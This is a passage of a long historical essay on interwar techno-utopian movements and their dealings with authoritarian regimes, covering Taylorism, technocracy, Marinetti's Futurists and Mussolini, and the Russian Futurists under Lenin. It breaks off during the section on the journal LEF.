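# Techno-utopian movements and authoritarian politics, from interwar Futurism to AI

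## What a techno-utopian movement is, and what counts as an alliance with a regime

A techno-utopian movement is an organised group which holds that technology, freed from present institutions, can bring about a radically better society. Several such movements flourished between the two world wars. In Italy, the poet F. T. Marinetti led the Futurists, who celebrated machines and war. In Soviet Russia, another poet, Aleksei Gastev, turned to the scientific study of labour. In the United States, Howard Scott's followers wanted engineers to run the economy. Some of these people served dictators, others were killed by them, and others had no dealings with dictators. Critics of today's technology industry cite the period as a warning about the people who build artificial intelligence. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what the older movements did.

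The first definition requires a movement to be organised. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described a technological utopia, but there was no movement until readers formed hundreds of clubs around it. A small, clear example is the New Machine, an association that the American engineer Henry Gantt helped to found in December 1916. Its members intended to gain political power and use it according to the standards of industrial efficiency. The definition excludes firms that only sell machines and engineers who only think machines are useful.

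Technocracy means rule by technical experts. A central bank is a limited example, because unelected economists set interest rates within a mandate that elected politicians can change. Scott's American organisation also used the word as its name, so here "the technocracy movement" means that organisation and "technocracy" alone means the general idea. Techno-utopians and technocrats overlap, but a poet who loves aeroplanes may not want engineers to govern, and few central bankers have a utopia in mind.

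An authoritarian regime is a government that voters cannot remove in free elections and that suppresses organised opposition. General Franco's Spain is the standard example. In 1964 the political scientist Juan Linz used Spain to define the term more narrowly. According to Linz and Stepan's *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, he wanted a name for a stable form of rule that was neither democratic nor totalitarian, tolerated limited pluralism and had no elaborate guiding ideology. The broader meaning suits a comparison that must include Stalin's Soviet Union, Hitler's Germany and Mussolini's Italy, although it puts very different dictatorships under one label.

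Fascism is harder to define. The term covers the ultranationalist, anti-democratic mass politics of Mussolini's Italy and similar regimes, such as Nazi Germany. The historian Robert Paxton doubts that doctrine defines it. In *The Five Stages of Fascism*, Paxton (1998) instead lists "mobilizing passions", among them the belief that one's group is a victim, the primacy of that group over every individual right, and the beauty of violence in its service. Paxton later adds, in *The Anatomy of Fascism*, a mass party of nationalist militants in "uneasy but effective collaboration with traditional elites". Many dictatorships do not fit this description. Linz (2002), in *Fascism, Breakdown of Democracy, Authoritarian and Totalitarian Regimes*, points out that the authoritarian governments of Estonia and Latvia arose in the 1930s partly in response to a perceived fascist threat. Paxton complained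 in 1998 that the word had become "the most banal of epithets", and applying it to present politics is disputed.

An alliance is support that a movement gives to a regime, or to a would-be regime, in exchange for influence, protection, money or office. Admiration alone does not count, nor does a similarity of ideas. The definition includes would-be regimes because the important bargains were often made before a regime took power. In *Touchstone Texts*, an essay on Paxton's work, Hause (2020) stresses that neither Mussolini nor Hitler took office by a coup. A king appointed Mussolini and a president appointed Hitler, largely within the constitution, after conservative politicians decided they could use the two men.

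### Scientific management

The factory was the model for much of what interwar reformers hoped to do to whole societies. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor devised scientific management, or Taylorism, to raise output by redesigning each movement a worker makes. As Taylor (1911) describes it in *Principles of Scientific Management*, a manager starts by finding ten or fifteen people especially skilful at a job, preferably in different firms and regions, and observes their exact motions and the tools they use. An observer times every motion with a stopwatch. The manager then removes the slow and useless motions and joins the quickest ones into a single series, which becomes the standard for everybody until someone finds a faster one. At least a day ahead, a planning department writes out what each worker should do, how to do it and how long it should take, and specialised foremen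 teach the workers to follow these instructions. A worker who completes the task properly within the time gets 30 to 100 per cent on top of ordinary wages.

Taylor's first illustration was the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A gang of about 75 men carried 92-pound bars up a plank into railway cars, and each man loaded an average of 12½ long tons a day. Taylor's team concluded that a first-class man could load 47 or 48 if he rested at the right moments and his arms were free of the load for 57 per cent of the day. They picked out one labourer, whom Taylor calls Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and had a man with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and sit down. By half past five Schmidt had loaded 47½ tons. His output had nearly quadrupled for about 60 per cent more pay, so the wage cost of a ton fell from roughly nine cents to four, not counting the pay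 of the man with the watch. Taylor says that only one man in eight in the gang could keep up this pace, and he concedes in a footnote that many people questioned the 47½-ton figure.

Scientific management also moved knowledge of how to do the work from the workers to the planning department. At the Midvale Steel Company, where Taylor had been a gang boss, the machinists had jointly held output to about a third of what he considered a good day's work. They could do so because they understood the jobs far better than their foremen did. Workers new to the system objected that they were "not allowed to think or move" without interference. Taylor answered that surgeons, too, learn under close supervision.

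This became a political idea because Taylor claimed it would end the quarrel between workers and owners. He told a committee of the House of Representatives that both sides would stop fighting over how to divide the surplus and work to enlarge it. The historian Charles Maier thinks Europeans cared more about this promise than about timing work with stopwatches. In *Between Taylorism and Technocracy* (1970), Maier says the promise offered an escape from class conflict, since neither side would have to lose if output grew fast enough and science settled what a fair day's work was. He also notes that in practice the supposedly impartial findings tended to favour management and left little room for collective bargaining.

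Admirers of industrial efficiency came from both the left and the right. Mussolini, once a socialist, changed his newspaper's subtitle in August 1918 from "Socialist Daily" to "Daily for Soldiers and Producers". That November the paper called for industrialists and workers to collaborate in production, and argued that class struggle was unnecessary if employers were intelligent. The German engineer Wichard von Moellendorff valued Taylorism as a "militarism of production" that would train workers to accept the division between managers and managed. Lenin described the Taylor system in April 1918 as a combination of bourgeois brutality and real scientific achievement, and wanted Soviet Russia to study, teach and adapt it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, a German socialist, argued in 1921 that it could assign people to occupations by competence rather than by training that depended on class.

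These people admired different things. Maier argues that in the West the method attracted those who denied that classes had to fight, whereas the Bolsheviks could adopt it because they believed they had already won the fight. Enthusiasm was also highest where parliamentary government seemed to be working badly. English managers had shown little interest before the war, in a country where the middle classes worried little about the social order.

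By the later 1920s conservative businessmen had taken up the cause, often under another name. The economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld, a great admirer of Henry Ford according to German History in Documents and Images, began writing in 1924 of "Fordism", meaning Ford's production methods and labour policies. Maier argues that Ford's example of cheap goods and high wages let industrialists defend large firms as they stood without giving any authority to independent engineers. Viewpoint Magazine's *Taylorism Between the Two Wars* (1983) dates manufacturers' "rationalizing" fever to 1925–1929. Link, in *From Taylorism to Human Relations*, finds that researchers in liberal and illiberal countries alike reacted against Taylor by turning to fatigue, dignity and the worker's emotions. This is a good reason not to infer a country's politics from its factory methods.

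### War, inflation and the Depression

Meanwhile, parliaments were losing public trust. During the First World War, governments had directed whole industries through boards of officials and businessmen, such as the War Industries Board in the United States and the raw-materials organisation that Moellendorff and the industrialist Walther Rathenau ran in Germany. People already impatient with party politics saw these boards as a working model of an economy run by experts. The war made the boards look better than they would have in peacetime, because generals would pay almost any price for output and, in Germany, as Maier explains, inflation pushed much of the cost onto people with fixed incomes. The Depression followed. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke compared election results across countries in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* and found that economic contraction raised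 the vote for right-wing extremists. Long, cumulative decline mattered as well as the state of the economy at the time of the election. The effect was greatest where democracy was new, where small parties could easily enter parliament, and where the country had lost the war. Their summary for VoxEU, an economic policy website, defines "anti-system" parties as those that openly advocate overthrowing the political system, so votes for them are fair, if indirect, evidence of lost trust in parliament.

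The collapse was far from general, however. Linz counts ten European democracies that survived the interwar years, or at least lasted until German occupation, and sixteen countries where the constitutional order broke down. Of those sixteen, he classes only Italy, Germany, Austria and Spain clearly as democracies; most of the others were still becoming democracies.

### Five outcomes and four questions

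A movement forms an alliance when it joins an authoritarian regime or a party on its way to founding one. Giuseppe Belluzzo's career is an individual example. In 1917 he headed an Italian national committee for science and technology and called for rationalising industry first and eventually transforming the state. He later became a Fascist economics minister.

Absorption goes further than this, because the regime takes over a movement's people, symbols or programme and ends its independence. Something close to this happened inside the Fascist party. Its statutes of autumn 1921 required local branches to list cooperative specialists in public services and economic life. In theory these "competence groups" would supply a general staff ready to take over the state. By 1923 leading members of the government presided over them. Their champion, the journalist Massimo Rocca, wanted the party to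 curb its local violence and work with the liberal elites. Mussolini found this position useful until he won the election of April 1924, and the party then dropped Rocca. Since the start of that year, the party had been turning the groups into technical councils with the explicit task of supporting the new rulers. Experts kept working for the regime, but they no longer had a body through which they might have bargained with it.

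A regime may also destroy a movement by banning it or by killing or imprisoning its leaders, even when the two have similar outlooks. In Romania, King Carol's dictatorship had Corneliu Codreanu, the leader of the fascist Legion of the Archangel, murdered in 1938, although the Legion shared the dictatorship's hostility to parliamentary democracy.

Resistance means refusing a regime's offers or organising against the regime. It is easy to confuse with a fifth outcome, in which the regime ignores the movement. After the First World War, a handful of French followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century thinker who had wanted the "productive" classes to govern, published an obscure journal called *Le Producteur*. Maier observes that would-be technocrats stayed far from influence as long as the French parliament functioned tolerably. If no dictator ever made such a group an offer,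 nobody knows whether it would have refused, though it may look principled in retrospect.

One movement can pass through several of these outcomes, and their order may matter more than any single label. The German conservatives around Franz von Papen joined Hitler in January 1933, believing they could manage him. On 30 June 1934 Hitler had several of Papen's senior staff killed, along with General von Schleicher, who had helped him to the chancellorship. Gustav von Kahr, who had resisted Hitler, died in the same purge. As state commissioner general with near-dictatorial powers in Bavaria, Kahr had ordered the police to stop Hitler's attempted coup in 1923.

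These untidy cases are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions of each: what the movement wanted, what it lacked, what the regime offered or threatened, and what the movement received in the end.

Manifestos alone don't show what a movement wanted. People who wrote about engineers in nearly the same language could want opposite things. The economist Thorstein Veblen hoped engineers would end absentee ownership, while Herbert Hoover, an engineer and later president, wanted them to remove waste from an economic order he thought basically sound. Programmes also change, and Paxton calls early fascist programmes poor guides to what fascists did in power. He notes that the first, of April 1919, included votes for women, the eight-hour day and heavy taxes on war profits. A movement may have lacked votes, money, an audience, legal safety or the command of armed men. A regime can make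 offers and threats at the same time. Whether the bargain was a good one depends on the date, as with Rocca, whose bargain was fair in 1923 but bad by the end of 1924.

Moellendorff's postwar plans are a useful first test case because no dictator was involved. He and the Social Democratic economics minister, Rudolf Wissell, wanted a pyramid of councils in which employers, workers and the state would jointly set prices and allocate raw materials. No party was willing to fight for the plan, and the Social Democrats could not decide whether planning would bring socialism closer or only make capitalism more orderly. The new German republic offered Moellendorff a post as under-secretary and did not threaten him. The cabinet rejected the plan in July 1919, and the advisory Reich Economic Council that was eventually set up was usually deadlocked.

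## Italian Futurism and Mussolini, 1909–1944

Unlike Moellendorff, the Italian Futurists bargained with a future dictator. They joined Mussolini in 1919, when he had very few followers, left him in 1920, and began to return after he became prime minister in 1922. Their leader, Marinetti, stayed with him until 1944. Because Marinetti both left and returned, we can see which of his demands he gave up and roughly what he got in exchange.

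### The manifesto of 1909

Marinetti was thirty-two, rich, and had almost no movement behind him when the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* published his first Futurist manifesto on 20 February 1909. *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (Marinetti, 1909) opens with a story. He and his friends have argued all night when they hear cars outside, and they drive off at speed. Marinetti swerves to avoid two wobbling cyclists, overturns in a ditch full of factory waste, and swallows some of it with delight. Fishermen haul out the car, and the friends, bruised and filthy, announce the eleven articles of their programme.

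Several articles of Marinetti's 1909 Futurist manifesto praise machines. In the fourth, he calls speed a new kind of beauty and ranks a roaring racing car above the *Victory of Samothrace*, the Greek statue in the Louvre. In the eleventh, he promises to sing of shipyards, railway stations, factories, locomotives and aeroplanes. In the seventh, he defines poetry as a violent attack on unknown forces, a line that the American investor Marc Andreessen adapted in 2023 for a manifesto about technology. Marinetti writes about machines as a driver and a spectator, and does not discuss how to build them, who should own them or who should work at them.

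The notorious ninth article glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene", together with militarism, patriotism and "scorn for woman". The tenth calls for destroying museums, libraries and "academies of every kind", and for fighting feminism. Marinetti attacks museums because he thinks Italy has been a dealer in second-hand clothes for too long, and he wants to free it from professors, antiquarians and tourist guides. He would allow one visit a year to the museums, as people visit a cemetery on All Souls' Day.

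The Futurists' scorn for women led them to opposing positions on suffrage. According to MacNett's *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge to Liberal Modernity*, some supported women's suffrage because they expected equality to hasten the end of femininity, romance and the family, while others opposed it because they feared it would have the opposite effect.

Judged by its manifesto alone, Futurism would barely count as a techno-utopian movement, because Marinetti said almost nothing about what a better society would look like. His politics were also unsettled. *Rome is Burning* (Sweat, 2018) describes a lecture Marinetti gave in Milan in June 1910 on the necessity and beauty of violence. Most of the audience were workers with anarchist or syndicalist convictions (syndicalists wanted trade unions to overthrow the existing order and run the economy). The audience liked his talk of destruction but shouted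 at him when he turned to patriotism. In a political programme of 1913, he said the word "Italy" should prevail over the word "freedom", a priority that foreshadows much of what he later gave up. Italians could have every freedom except that of being cowards, pacifists or anti-Italian.

### The campaign for war

When war broke out in August 1914, Italy stayed neutral despite its formal alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Futurists wanted to fight Austria, which still ruled the Italian-speaking cities of Trento and Trieste. *Futurism and the Birth of Fascism* (Donátková, 2020) describes their campaign. After the first act of a Puccini opera in Milan on 15 September, Marinetti unrolled an Italian flag from the upper gallery while the painter Carlo Carrà, opposite him, tore up a cloth in the Austrian colours. The next day they burned an Austrian flag in the city's main shopping arcade,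 and Marinetti and several others went to prison for some days. The painter Giacomo Balla designed "anti-neutral" clothes in the national colours. The group also declared the watermelon Italy's national fruit because a ripe one has more red than green or white.

Unlike the Futurists, Mussolini at first opposed the war. In August 1914 he filled *Avanti!*, the Socialist Party daily he edited, with headlines against it. In October Massimo Rocca, a journalist who would later champion the Fascist competence groups, accused him in print of lacking the courage to write what he thought. Within two weeks Mussolini had published an article against absolute neutrality and resigned as editor. He soon started a new paper, *Il Popolo d'Italia*, with financial help from industrialists, and the Socialists expelled him. In February 1915 Marinetti told an interviewer that Mussolini's recent rebellions showed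 "Futurist awareness". On 12 April police in Rome arrested both men at the same demonstration, an event Marinetti later called crucial for his political direction.

The Futurists probably did little to bring Italy into the war. The government committed itself to the Allies in a secret treaty on 26 April, before the large demonstrations of May, which Marinetti mostly stayed out of. Two of his fellow Futurists, the Florentine writers Giovanni Papini and Ardengo Soffici, complained that the Milan group's demonstrations were few and small, and that Balla's clothes were an empty gesture. They left the movement in February 1915, along with the poet Aldo Palazzeschi.

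The campaign did acquaint the Futurists with Mussolini and give them practice in a kind of politics. Donátková sees the rowdy evenings at which Futurists "conquered" backward-looking cities as a precedent for the Fascist conquest of Socialist towns. The comparison has some merit, although a brawl in a theatre is much less violent than an armed raid on a union hall.

### A party with a plan for engineers

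Marinetti volunteered for the army and in 1917 was in hospital with a wound. By then the war had broken up his circle. Umberto Boccioni, its leading sculptor, had died on military service, and others had drifted away. Marinetti decided to start a political party that people could join whatever they thought of modern art.

The Futurist party's programme, published in Florence on 11 February 1918 in the newspaper *L'Italia Futurista* (1918), finally described the society the movement wanted. Industrialists, farmers, engineers and merchants would sit in a reformed parliament. It would have as few professors and lawyers as possible, since Marinetti thought lawyers were always opportunists. If this "rational and practical" parliament failed, the party would abolish it and hand government to twenty technicians. An assembly of twenty people under thirty would replace the Senate and keep the technicians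 alert. Voters would elect both bodies by universal suffrage, an unusual way to choose technocrats. Marinetti didn't explain how voters could judge technical competence, or what would happen if the technicians also failed.

Much of the rest could have come from a socialist party. The Futurists wanted votes for women, equal pay, an eight-hour day, old-age pensions, the right to strike, a free press, elected judges and an end to the political police. They would confiscate half of all profits from war contracts, prepare the gradual socialisation of land, and give land to veterans, with payment spread over up to fifty years. They also proposed to dismiss two-thirds of civil servants and double the pay of department heads. They would reduce the army to a small force with a very large number of trained officers once Austria-Hungary had collapsed.

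Marinetti called hostility to the Church the basis of the whole programme. He wanted to rid Italy of its churches, priests, nuns, madonnas, candles and bells, and he ruled out compromise. The wartime censor cut part of this passage. He was vaguer about the monarchy in 1918, naming Italy as the "only sovereign" in the programme but writing little about what form of government should follow. A later Futurist leaflet openly listed the monarchy, the papacy, parliament and marriage among the things from which Italy needed liberating.

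### The alliance of 1919

The party had a programme but few supporters, so it looked for recruits among the Arditi, the assault troops of the Italian army, many of whom found civilian life difficult after the war. Futurists helped them form a veterans' association, and Marinetti and a captain named Ferruccio Vecchi set up its first branch in Marinetti's Milan apartment. Mussolini also wanted the Arditi's support. He had met Marinetti in Genoa in June 1918 and liked the programme's promises to veterans.

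Marinetti had few illusions about his new ally Mussolini. In a diary entry of 4 December 1918, which Donátková quotes, he wrote: "I sense the reactionary in the making in this violent, agitated temperament". Mussolini had just told him that everyone dreamed of a republic, but that he himself might well go beyond it and arrive at a monarchy. Marinetti also thought that Mussolini wanted to be rich and no longer cared about the people he came from. "He can't take his big eyes off my expensive raincoat", he wrote.

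On 23 March 1919 Mussolini founded the Fasci di Combattimento, or combat leagues, at a meeting in Piazza San Sepolcro in Milan. Futurists, Arditi, syndicalists and former socialists attended, and Marinetti joined the central committee. He and the syndicalist Alceste De Ambris wrote the manifesto that *Il Popolo d'Italia* published on 6 June. Much of it resembled the Futurist programme, including the calls to abolish the Senate and seize Church property. Paxton distrusts such early programmes, and some of the men who made these promises were not among those who later governed.

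In April, before the elections, Futurists and Arditi set fire to the Milan offices of *Avanti!*, the paper Mussolini had edited less than five years earlier. Marinetti later greatly exaggerated his part in the attack and claimed that the day had transformed Milan. The attack showed Mussolini that these allies were willing to fight socialists in the street, and he needed such people.

That autumn the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio occupied the Adriatic port of Fiume, now Rijeka, with about two thousand soldiers, because the peace settlement had not given it to Italy. Marinetti went there hoping to extend the occupation into a revolution in Italy. D'Annunzio refused, and Marinetti left, calling him a "maniac of beautiful gestures". Back in Milan he campaigned for the Fascists. At one rally he spoke directly after Mussolini and called for the expulsion of the papacy from Italy. Mussolini, who had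 not mentioned the Church, neither contradicted him nor agreed.

In the election of 16 November 1919, the Fascists won 4,657 of 270,000 votes in Milan, less than 2 per cent, while the Socialists took about half. Police arrested Mussolini, Marinetti and Vecchi two days later. Marinetti spent three weeks in San Vittore prison, where, according to Donátková, he decided to leave the Fasci.

### The break and its aftermath

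Marinetti and several other Futurists resigned from the Fascist movement on 29 May 1920. They had failed to commit it to abolishing the monarchy or expelling the Church, and they objected to what Marinetti called a "transition to reaction". Mussolini had learned from the 1919 election that he could not outbid the Socialists for left-wing votes, and he needed the support of people whom the Futurists' demands would frighten.

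The resignation was principled, but the Futurists gave up little by leaving, since the Fasci had no seats in parliament and no jobs to distribute. Donátková gives the Fasci's membership at the end of 1920 as 20,615; a year later the new Fascist party had 249,036 members. Most of this growth followed the Futurists' departure and came as Fascist squads attacked the Socialists across northern Italy. The Futurist Political Party fell apart within months. Some members stayed with the Fascists and others joined the Socialists. Mario Carli, who had co-founded the party's newspaper, *Roma Futurista*, used another journal to seek common ground between nationalists and Bolsheviks. Marinetti withdrew from politics for two years.

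In this period the Marxist Antonio Gramsci, a Turin journalist and soon a founder of the Italian Communist Party, made the best case for the Futurists. On 5 January 1921, in *Marinetti the Revolutionary* (Gramsci, 1921), he recalled that before the war groups of workers had often defended the Futurists against professional artists and men of letters, and he thought the workers had been right. He argued that a revolutionary government could take over a factory and keep it producing the same goods, but could not order new poetry according to a plan. In his view, somebody first had to destroy the old cultural hierarchies, and the Futurists had done so without worrying whether their own works were any better. He called their idea that an industrial age needed new art and new language "absolutely Marxist", and noted that they had reached it when the Socialists had no interest in the question.

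Gramsci soon changed his mind about the Futurists, though not about the idea. In 1922 he wrote a letter on Italian Futurism answering questions from Leon Trotsky, who had reason to ask because the Futurists he knew in Russia had sided with the Bolsheviks. Gramsci reported that the Italian movement had lost its character since the war. He wrote that Marinetti had married and preferred to give his energy to his wife, and that the movement now included monarchists, communists, republicans and fascists.

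Other evidence supports Gramsci on this mixture. Routledge's encyclopedia of modernism cites a manifesto of mechanical art that Ivo Pannaggi and Vinicio Paladini signed in 1922 as an example of the movement's left wing. The departures are harder to sort politically. Carrà and Gino Severini had left the movement by then, and Papini and Soffici much earlier, but Soffici and Carrà both came to support the Fascist regime. According to Sweat, many Futurists gave up politics for good around the time of Marinetti's return.

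### The return and its rewards

Mussolini took office at the end of October 1922, and Marinetti soon reconciled with him. In 1923 Marinetti praised the new leader's "marvelous Futurist temperament", without mentioning his own resignation three years earlier. Mussolini used Futurist language too, telling an audience at a motor transport company in January 1923 that his was a "government of speed". By 1924 Marinetti had published *Futurismo e Fascismo*, a book that described the Fascists' rise to power as the fulfilment of Futurism's *minimum* programme, which let him praise the government while postponing everything he had resigned over.

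The critic Giuseppe Prezzolini argued in 1923, as Sweat recounts, that Fascism and Futurism were incompatible. The Fascists invoked ancient Rome, respected authority and wanted Latin taught everywhere, while the Futurists wanted free verse, no museums and no moralising. Prezzolini was right that the doctrines conflicted, but he underestimated how many Futurist doctrines Marinetti would give up.

Above all, Marinetti wanted the government to recognise Futurism as its official art, but he had strong competitors. In 1922 the critic Margherita Sarfatti, Mussolini's lover and later his biographer, gathered a group of Milan painters under the name Novecento ("twentieth century"). They favoured solid figures and a modern version of the Italian classical tradition, and two of them, Mario Sironi and Achille Funi, had been Futurists. Mussolini spoke at their exhibitions in 1923 and 1926, but at the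 first he also said he had no wish to create a state art, and he never gave either group a monopoly. Several rivals for his favour were more useful to him than one official school, whose members might have formed their own views on policy. Sarfatti's group lost ground in the 1930s, and Sarfatti, who was Jewish, left the country after the racial laws of 1938.

The regime rewarded Marinetti personally in March 1929, weeks after Mussolini signed the Lateran Pacts with the papacy. Marinetti, who had once promised to destroy academies of every kind, became a member of the new Royal Academy of Italy, with a salary and the title of Excellency. The appointment gave the regime a famous modernist, and it gave Marinetti some standing to protect Futurist artists. They could exhibit, win commissions and work on Fascist displays, but they had to compete with everyone else.

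The table compares some of the demands of 1918 with what Mussolini's government did.

| Futurist demand, 1918 | Under Mussolini |
|---|---|
| Expel the Church from Italy | Treaty and concordat with the papacy, 1929 |
| Abolish the Senate | The king's appointed Senate survived |
| Elected technicians in place of a failed parliament | An unelected chamber of party and corporate representatives, 1939 |
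| Votes for women | A limited local vote in 1925; local elections abolished soon afterwards |
| Eight-hour day | Enacted in 1923, with many exceptions |
| Right to strike and a free press | Strikes banned in 1926, opposition newspapers suppressed |
| Abolish the political police | A new secret political police |

Only the eight-hour day survived in recognisable form. The 1939 chamber did bring producers into the legislature, but without the universal suffrage meant to hold the technicians accountable.

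Futurist art followed the government's interests more closely over time. MacNett draws on the historian Ernest Ialongo for two examples. The movement took up *aeropittura*, painting inspired by flight, in 1929, while Italy was building up its air force. In 1931 it launched Futurist sacred art, and Marinetti now wanted Futurists to paint the madonnas he had once wanted to free Italy from. He also travelled as a spokesman for the regime, recruited for the invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and went to fight there himself at fifty-eight.

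### Modern art and the racial laws

Marinetti's loyalty to Mussolini did not protect Futurism from attacks by other Fascists. The Nazis held their exhibition of "degenerate art" in 1937, and some Italian Fascists wanted a similar purge. The most aggressive were Roberto Farinacci, the party boss of Cremona, and the journalist Telesio Interlandi. In the autumn of 1938, as the government was issuing its laws against Jews, Interlandi's newspapers attacked modern art, including Futurist work, as foreign, Bolshevik and Jewish.

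Marinetti spoke at a protest meeting in Rome that December, and the Futurist journal *Artecrazia* published replies to the attacks until the authorities closed it in early 1939. Italy never held an exhibition like the one in Munich. Marinetti's resistance was probably one reason, although the education minister, Giuseppe Bottai, also protected modern artists and had far more power.

Marinetti defended Italian modern art mainly by arguing that it was Italian and Fascist, and therefore not Jewish. This argument defended the art without challenging the persecution of Jews. Some historians give the Futurists credit for objecting to racist policies and to German censorship. Ialongo's *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and Fascist Italy's Racial Turn* (2018), subtitled "Accommodating the Regime and Legitimating Persecution", is much harsher. Defending colleagues against a smear took some courage in 1938,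 but Marinetti did not resign from the Academy or break with Mussolini over the racial laws, although he had once broken with him over the Church.

The chapter on the 1930s in Ialongo's *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti* (2016) is titled "Isolation and Impotence" and covers the dangers of being both "too Fascist" and "not Fascist enough". Marinetti nevertheless volunteered for the Russian front in 1942, in his mid-sixties. In July 1943 the king dismissed Mussolini and had him arrested. German troops freed him, and he became head of a puppet state in northern Italy, known as the Salò republic after the town on Lake Garda that housed several of its offices. Marinetti supported the republic. He died at Bellagio, on Lake Como, in December 1944.

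### What the historians disagree about

The philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote in May 1924 that "the ideological origins of Fascism can be found in Futurism". He was thinking of the street fighting and the worship of youth. The historian Emilio Gentile (not the Fascist philosopher Giovanni Gentile) has since developed this view most fully. In his account, Futurism belonged to a broader "modernist nationalism", which wanted to modernise Italy through a revolution in its culture and character. Futurism thereby helped to give Fascism its myths and political style.

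The texts of 1909 and 1919 support this reading well, but Fascism had other sources too. Donátková points out that Nationalists and some syndicalists also wanted a new elite to replace the liberals, and that the philosopher Georges Sorel's belief in regenerating violence reached several groups at once. Much of the Fascist ceremonial came from Fiume, where D'Annunzio held dialogues with the crowd from a balcony and his followers used the raised-arm salute. The black shirts came from the Arditi. The break of 1920 narrows the claim further. If Futurism was a source of Fascism, Mussolini drew on it very selectively, keeping its enthusiasm for war, speed and youth but discarding its attack on the Church and its proposals for a republic and elected technicians.

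Martin warns against hindsight in *Intersecting Planes*, since Mussolini's followers were themselves unsure what Fascism stood for between 1919 and 1922. They were also not alone in borrowing from Futurism, which partly influenced Gramsci's hopes for a workers' state based on factory councils. A taste for dynamism and rupture was evidently compatible with more than one kind of politics.

Other scholars treat Futurism as a separate movement that lost. In *Futurism and Politics*, Berghaus (1996) stresses the Futurists' break with Fascism in 1920 and those who opposed the regime, including some who took up arms. Ulrich Schmid, whose argument MacNett summarises, thinks the link with Fascism has been overstated, because Marinetti never obtained an official arts policy in Futurism's favour. The 1920 break fits this account very well, but the Futurists' later return to Fascism does not. Marinetti's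 failure to secure such a policy is also weak evidence of distance, since a movement can support a regime without becoming its official art. MacNett similarly objects that official favour is only one sign of alignment.

In the abstract of his dissertation, *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti*, Ialongo (2009) observes that most studies separate a radical, "heroic" period before 1920 from a less palatable one under the regime. He concentrates on the later period, which other scholars preferred to pass over, and argues that Marinetti moved steadily closer to Fascism during the 1920s and 1930s and adjusted the movement's art to suit Mussolini's policies. On this account, Marinetti was a client of the regime. The timing could suggest opportunism, since he left the Fascists when they had nothing to give and came back when they controlled the state.

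But opportunism alone cannot explain why Marinetti still supported Mussolini at the end. By late 1943 Mussolini had little to offer a sick man of sixty-six, and the Allies were advancing up the peninsula. Perhaps Marinetti was too compromised to go anywhere else, but it seems more likely that he believed in the cause. Ialongo himself describes him as becoming a fervent Fascist. Donátková leaves open whether he returned out of faith in the leader, fear for Italy or calculation. He could have had more than one of these motives. Marinetti had put Italy above freedom in 1913, six years before the Fasci existed, and once he accepted that Mussolini embodied Italy, he could give up his republicanism and his opposition to the Church.

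The three readings partly describe different periods and different people. Between 1918 and 1920 the Futurists had their own party, programme and newspaper, and their alliance with Mussolini was a real bargain between two weak groups. After 1922 they had no party, and Marinetti bargained mainly as an individual. Fascism never completely absorbed the movement's art, because Marinetti kept its name and its artists until he died. The political absorption was complete well before he entered the Academy, and the break of 1920 had made it easier, because most of the Futurists who might have held him to the old programme had left.

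## Russian Futurists and labour scientists under the Bolsheviks

The Russian Futurists offered themselves to a party that already governed, whereas Marinetti had attached himself to a politician with hardly any followers. After the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, most established writers and artists kept away from them, but a few avant-garde poets and painters saw an opportunity. Researchers who wanted to make a science of human labour and use it to train a new kind of worker soon followed. The two groups overlapped. Aleksei Gastev, the leading labour scientist, was also a well-known poet whose verse was reviewed in the Futurists' journal. Both groups lived on state money at a time when private patrons were disappearing.

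### Futurists in office

Vladimir Mayakovsky was the best known of the Russian Futurists. The tsarist police had jailed him three times in his teens for political activity, and before the war he had toured Russia with poets who wore radishes in their buttonholes and painted dogs and aeroplanes on their faces. According to *An Insatiable Thief in his Soul*, Salmon's essay on Bengt Jangfeldt's biography of the poet, Mayakovsky welcomed the revolution without reservation, while writers such as Maxim Gorky and Anna Akhmatova doubted or resisted it. His circle argued that Futurism, as the most advanced art, belonged with the proletariat, the most advanced class.

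Anatoly Lunacharsky, the commissar of education, needed artists who would work with him. In 1918 he set up a fine-arts section under the painter David Shterenberg. Vladimir Tatlin headed its Moscow branch, and in Petrograd it employed Mayakovsky and the critics Osip Brik and Nikolai Punin. They published a weekly, *Art of the Commune*, bought avant-garde paintings for new museums and helped reorganise the art schools. For a year or two they had more official power over art than Marinetti ever got from Mussolini. But Lunacharsky refused to make Futurism the state's official art, and warned them in their own weekly against writing as if they were the government.

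Lenin disliked nearly everything the Futurists did. When artists covered Petrograd in Cubist decorations for the first anniversary of the revolution, he accused them of using the people's property for private tricks. Lunacharsky (1924) recalls in *Lenin and Art* that Lenin was delighted with a bas-relief the artist Natan Altman gave him, but asked Lunacharsky whether it was Futurist.

On 6 May 1921 Lenin discovered that the education commissariat had approved 5,000 copies of Mayakovsky's long poem *150,000,000*. In a note, *To A. V. Lunacharsky* (1921), Lenin called the poem "double-dyed stupidity", proposed 1,500 copies at most, "for libraries and cranks", and added that Lunacharsky deserved a flogging for his Futurism. The same day, in *To M. N. Pokrovsky* (1921), he asked Lunacharsky's deputy, the historian Mikhail Pokrovsky, for help in fighting the Futurists, suggested publishing them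 no more than twice a year, and wondered whether Pokrovsky could find some "reliable anti-futurists".

The two notes are good evidence of the Futurists' standing in 1921. They had enough support inside the commissariat that Lenin, the head of the government, had to look for allies to oppose a print run. But they owed this support mostly to one sympathetic commissar, and Lenin was already trying to ration their paper. He could enjoy Mayakovsky's work when he agreed with its politics. In 1922 he praised Mayakovsky's satire on bureaucrats' endless meetings, saying that he could not judge the poetry but could vouch for the politics.

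### LEF and its publisher

In 1923 Mayakovsky, Brik and the playwright Sergei Tretyakov started the journal *LEF*, short for Left Front of the Arts. Its contributors wanted artists to stop making objects for contemplation and work on posters, clothes, advertisements and newspapers. Tretyakov divided their aims into a maximum programme, to merge art with life and retrain people's emotions, and a minimum programme, to put the Futurists' skill with language at the service of "the practical tasks of the day". Coenen and Kazakova (2021) quote both in *Utopian Grammars of Human-Machine Interaction*. Marinetti drew the same distinction a year later to explain why Mussolini had carried out so little of Futurism.

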